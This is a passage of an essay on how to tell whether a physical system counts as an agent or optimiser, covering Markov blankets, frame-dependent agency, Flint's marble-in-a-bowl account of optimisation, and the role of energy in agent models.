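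This means the vibrations inside the granite can count as a belief about the hammer. For a similar reason, the scratches on the earlier block could count as beliefs about a window. To read either belief, someone would have to work out the right probabilities separately. Friston and colleagues say only that the object looks as if it makes inferences, but granite looks that way only to someone who already has the theory.

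In 2022, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues objected that a Markov blanket was originally a feature of statistical models. It indicates which variables we can ignore when predicting others, and they argued that this doesn't make it a physical boundary between an agent and the world. In the case of the granite, we have no statistical reason to choose the surface, because any two neighbouring shells would do as a blanket, including two in the middle of the block or two thin layers of air a metre away from it.

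Miguel Aguilera and colleagues raised a more technical objection in the same year. They examined some of the simplest systems to which the theory could apply and found that its conditions held for only a narrow range of them. Some of these conditions concerned a system's steady state, meaning the long-run probabilities of its states. Friston and colleagues' version of the theory deals with whole histories and doesn't assume a steady state. This weakens the objection about which systems qualify, but it doesn't help us choose between shells.

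A blanket that stays in one place also can't follow a glider. In 2025, Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead proposed an algorithm that finds blankets from data and lets them move. It labels each small element as part of an object's interior, its boundary or its surroundings, and the labels can change over time. They tried it on examples including a burning fuse and Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which hanging steel balls knock against each other. Such a method could help us find the objects on an unlabelled table, but we would still have to work out which of them are agents, since hardly anyone would call Newton's cradle an agent.

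### Whether every verdict needs a frame

All of these methods require choices about which histories, states or patterns to consider. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, conclude that this is unavoidable. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal.
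2. Whether a system meets each of these conditions depends on a choice that the system doesn't settle.
3. These choices are arbitrary.
4. Whether a system is an agent is therefore relative to a set of such choices, which they call a reference frame.

They support the second step with examples for each condition. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the world, depending on how the person is using it. A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over could count as performing the action of falling, even though the energy came from the ball. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts as adapting, but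 not if the rule itself has to change.

Whether the tapped granite block counts as an agent can depend on the frame. In a permissive frame, it does. The block is the source of its sound because the vibration comes from inside it, its goal is to match the tap, and it adapts by sounding louder after harder taps. In a stricter frame, it fails three of the four conditions because the energy came from the hammer, matching the tap isn't a meaningful goal, and the way the block responds to taps never changes.

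However, some of these examples involve choosing an object, such as whether the stick is part of the person, while others involve choosing a meaning, such as whether a fixed rule can count as "adaptive". People can disagree about how tall someone must be to count as tall without that person's height being relative. Once we have settled on an object and a meaning, whether the object fits is an ordinary fact. Abel and colleagues expect frames to be necessary however people end up defining agency, but their examples of goals and adaptation partly depend on the definition being unsettled.

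The claim that the choices are arbitrary also goes further than the examples support. Abel and colleagues say that nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries, that many systems are adaptive in one frame and not in another, and that in some cases the choice of causal variables determines whether a model contains an agent. Some systems could still be agents in every reasonable frame, or in none. Similarly, observers in different frames of reference can measure different speeds for a train but still agree on whether it hit another train.

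Abel and colleagues don't offer a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame. One possible principle they mention, based on Dennett's intentional stance, is to prefer the frames that help us predict or explain the most. This would probably rule out the frame in which granite wants to match its taps, because the physics of vibrations already predicts the sound. The remaining frames might then give the same answer about granite but different answers about thermostats. So even if agency is relative to a frame, some answers can be better than others.

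### A marble in a bowl

Alex Flint's essay *The Ground of Optimization* defines optimisation without separating an agent from its environment. As *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* summarises it, an optimising system is one that moves towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting states (its "basin of attraction"), even if something disturbs it on the way. The whole system does the optimising, so we don't need to decide which part is the agent or which variables pass between the parts.

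A marble in a bowl meets this definition, because it ends up at the bottom wherever we release it inside the bowl, even if we nudge it on the way. We don't have to say whether the marble is the agent and the bowl its environment, or the other way round. The tapped block also meets the definition, since it goes silent again after a very wide range of taps.

Flint has two measures that help to separate such cases from more interesting ones. One is robustness, which is how large or varied the disturbances can be before the system no longer reaches its target. The marble recovers from a nudge in any direction, unless the nudge knocks it over the rim. A person carrying the marble to the bottom of the bowl could pick it up from the floor and continue.

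A system is retargetable if a small change would give it a different target. Turning a thermostat's dial a few degrees gives the room a new target temperature. If we tilt the bowl slightly, the marble settles in a slightly different place, but we would have to reshape the bowl to make it settle near the rim. A tapped block has almost nothing to adjust.

The thermostat scores higher than the marble on these measures, which seems right. But we still face some of the earlier choices in another form, because we have to decide what belongs to the system, which target states to look at and which disturbances to allow. If the system is the marble without the bowl, there is no reason for it to end up in any particular place.

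A table of ideal billiard balls poses a further difficulty because its dynamics are reversible. If we release the balls from a thousand different starting states, there will be a thousand different states at every later time, so the possibilities never narrow to a small set of targets. A real marble's possibilities seem to narrow only because, as in the granite AND gate, the differences between its starting states turn into heat, whose details we ignore.

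So in a reversible world, a system can be an optimising system only under a description that leaves something out. That doesn't make the description wrong, but it means that optimising needs somewhere for the lost information to go. (The Game of Life doesn't have this restriction, because different patterns can turn into the same one.)

### Channels that leave out energy

Most of the approaches so far describe how an object and its surroundings affect each other only in terms of information. The blog post *Rationalists are missing a core piece for agent-like structure* objects that this ignores energy. People take in energy as food and use it to push things around, as well as receiving and sending signals.

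According to the post, researchers often ignore this partly because they think of the brain as an agent that pilots the body. About 80 percent of the body's energy goes to other parts, such as the muscles and organs, so on this view most of it seems to be used outside the agent. If we draw the boundary at the skin instead, eating becomes one of the agent's main interactions with its environment.

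The post's main example is a video of moving cubes. Most of the information in the video may be about scratches and patterns of light, while a few numbers are enough to describe how the cubes move. But a scratch involves very little matter compared with a whole cube, so an observer that tries to capture as much information as possible will spend most of its effort on details that hardly matter physically.

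One commenter replies that most energy doesn't matter either. The oceans contain an enormous amount, but in a form that nobody can use. Only free energy, the part that can do work, matters, and an agent that learns about the world will soon notice where to find it. The author agrees that free energy is especially important, but doubts that mathematical models of agents give it enough attention. Standard decision problems such as Markov decision processes don't require energy to be conserved. Neither do the equations for the usual loop between policy and environment, so they allow a single action to heat a whole city without using any energy.

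A thermostat can show how much of this objection an information measure could answer. Suppose it switches a one-watt heater in a concert hall. The switch still sends one bit to the heater each round, but the heater barely warms the hall, so the hall's temperature carries almost no information about the switch. If we measure the channel from the switch to the hall's temperature, rather than just to the heater, its capacity is close to zero, which correctly suggests that this thermostat can't control the hall's temperature.

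That answer fails if a thermometer is good enough to detect the one-watt heater's tiny effect on the hall. The capacity then rises to almost one bit per round, the same as for a heater that makes the hall comfortable, because the thermometer can distinguish the results in both cases. To know whether an object can cause a particular outcome, we also need to know how much energy the outcome takes and where that energy would come from. An ideal billiard-ball gate could switch the heater on and off without using up any energy, but warming the hall would take as much heat as before.
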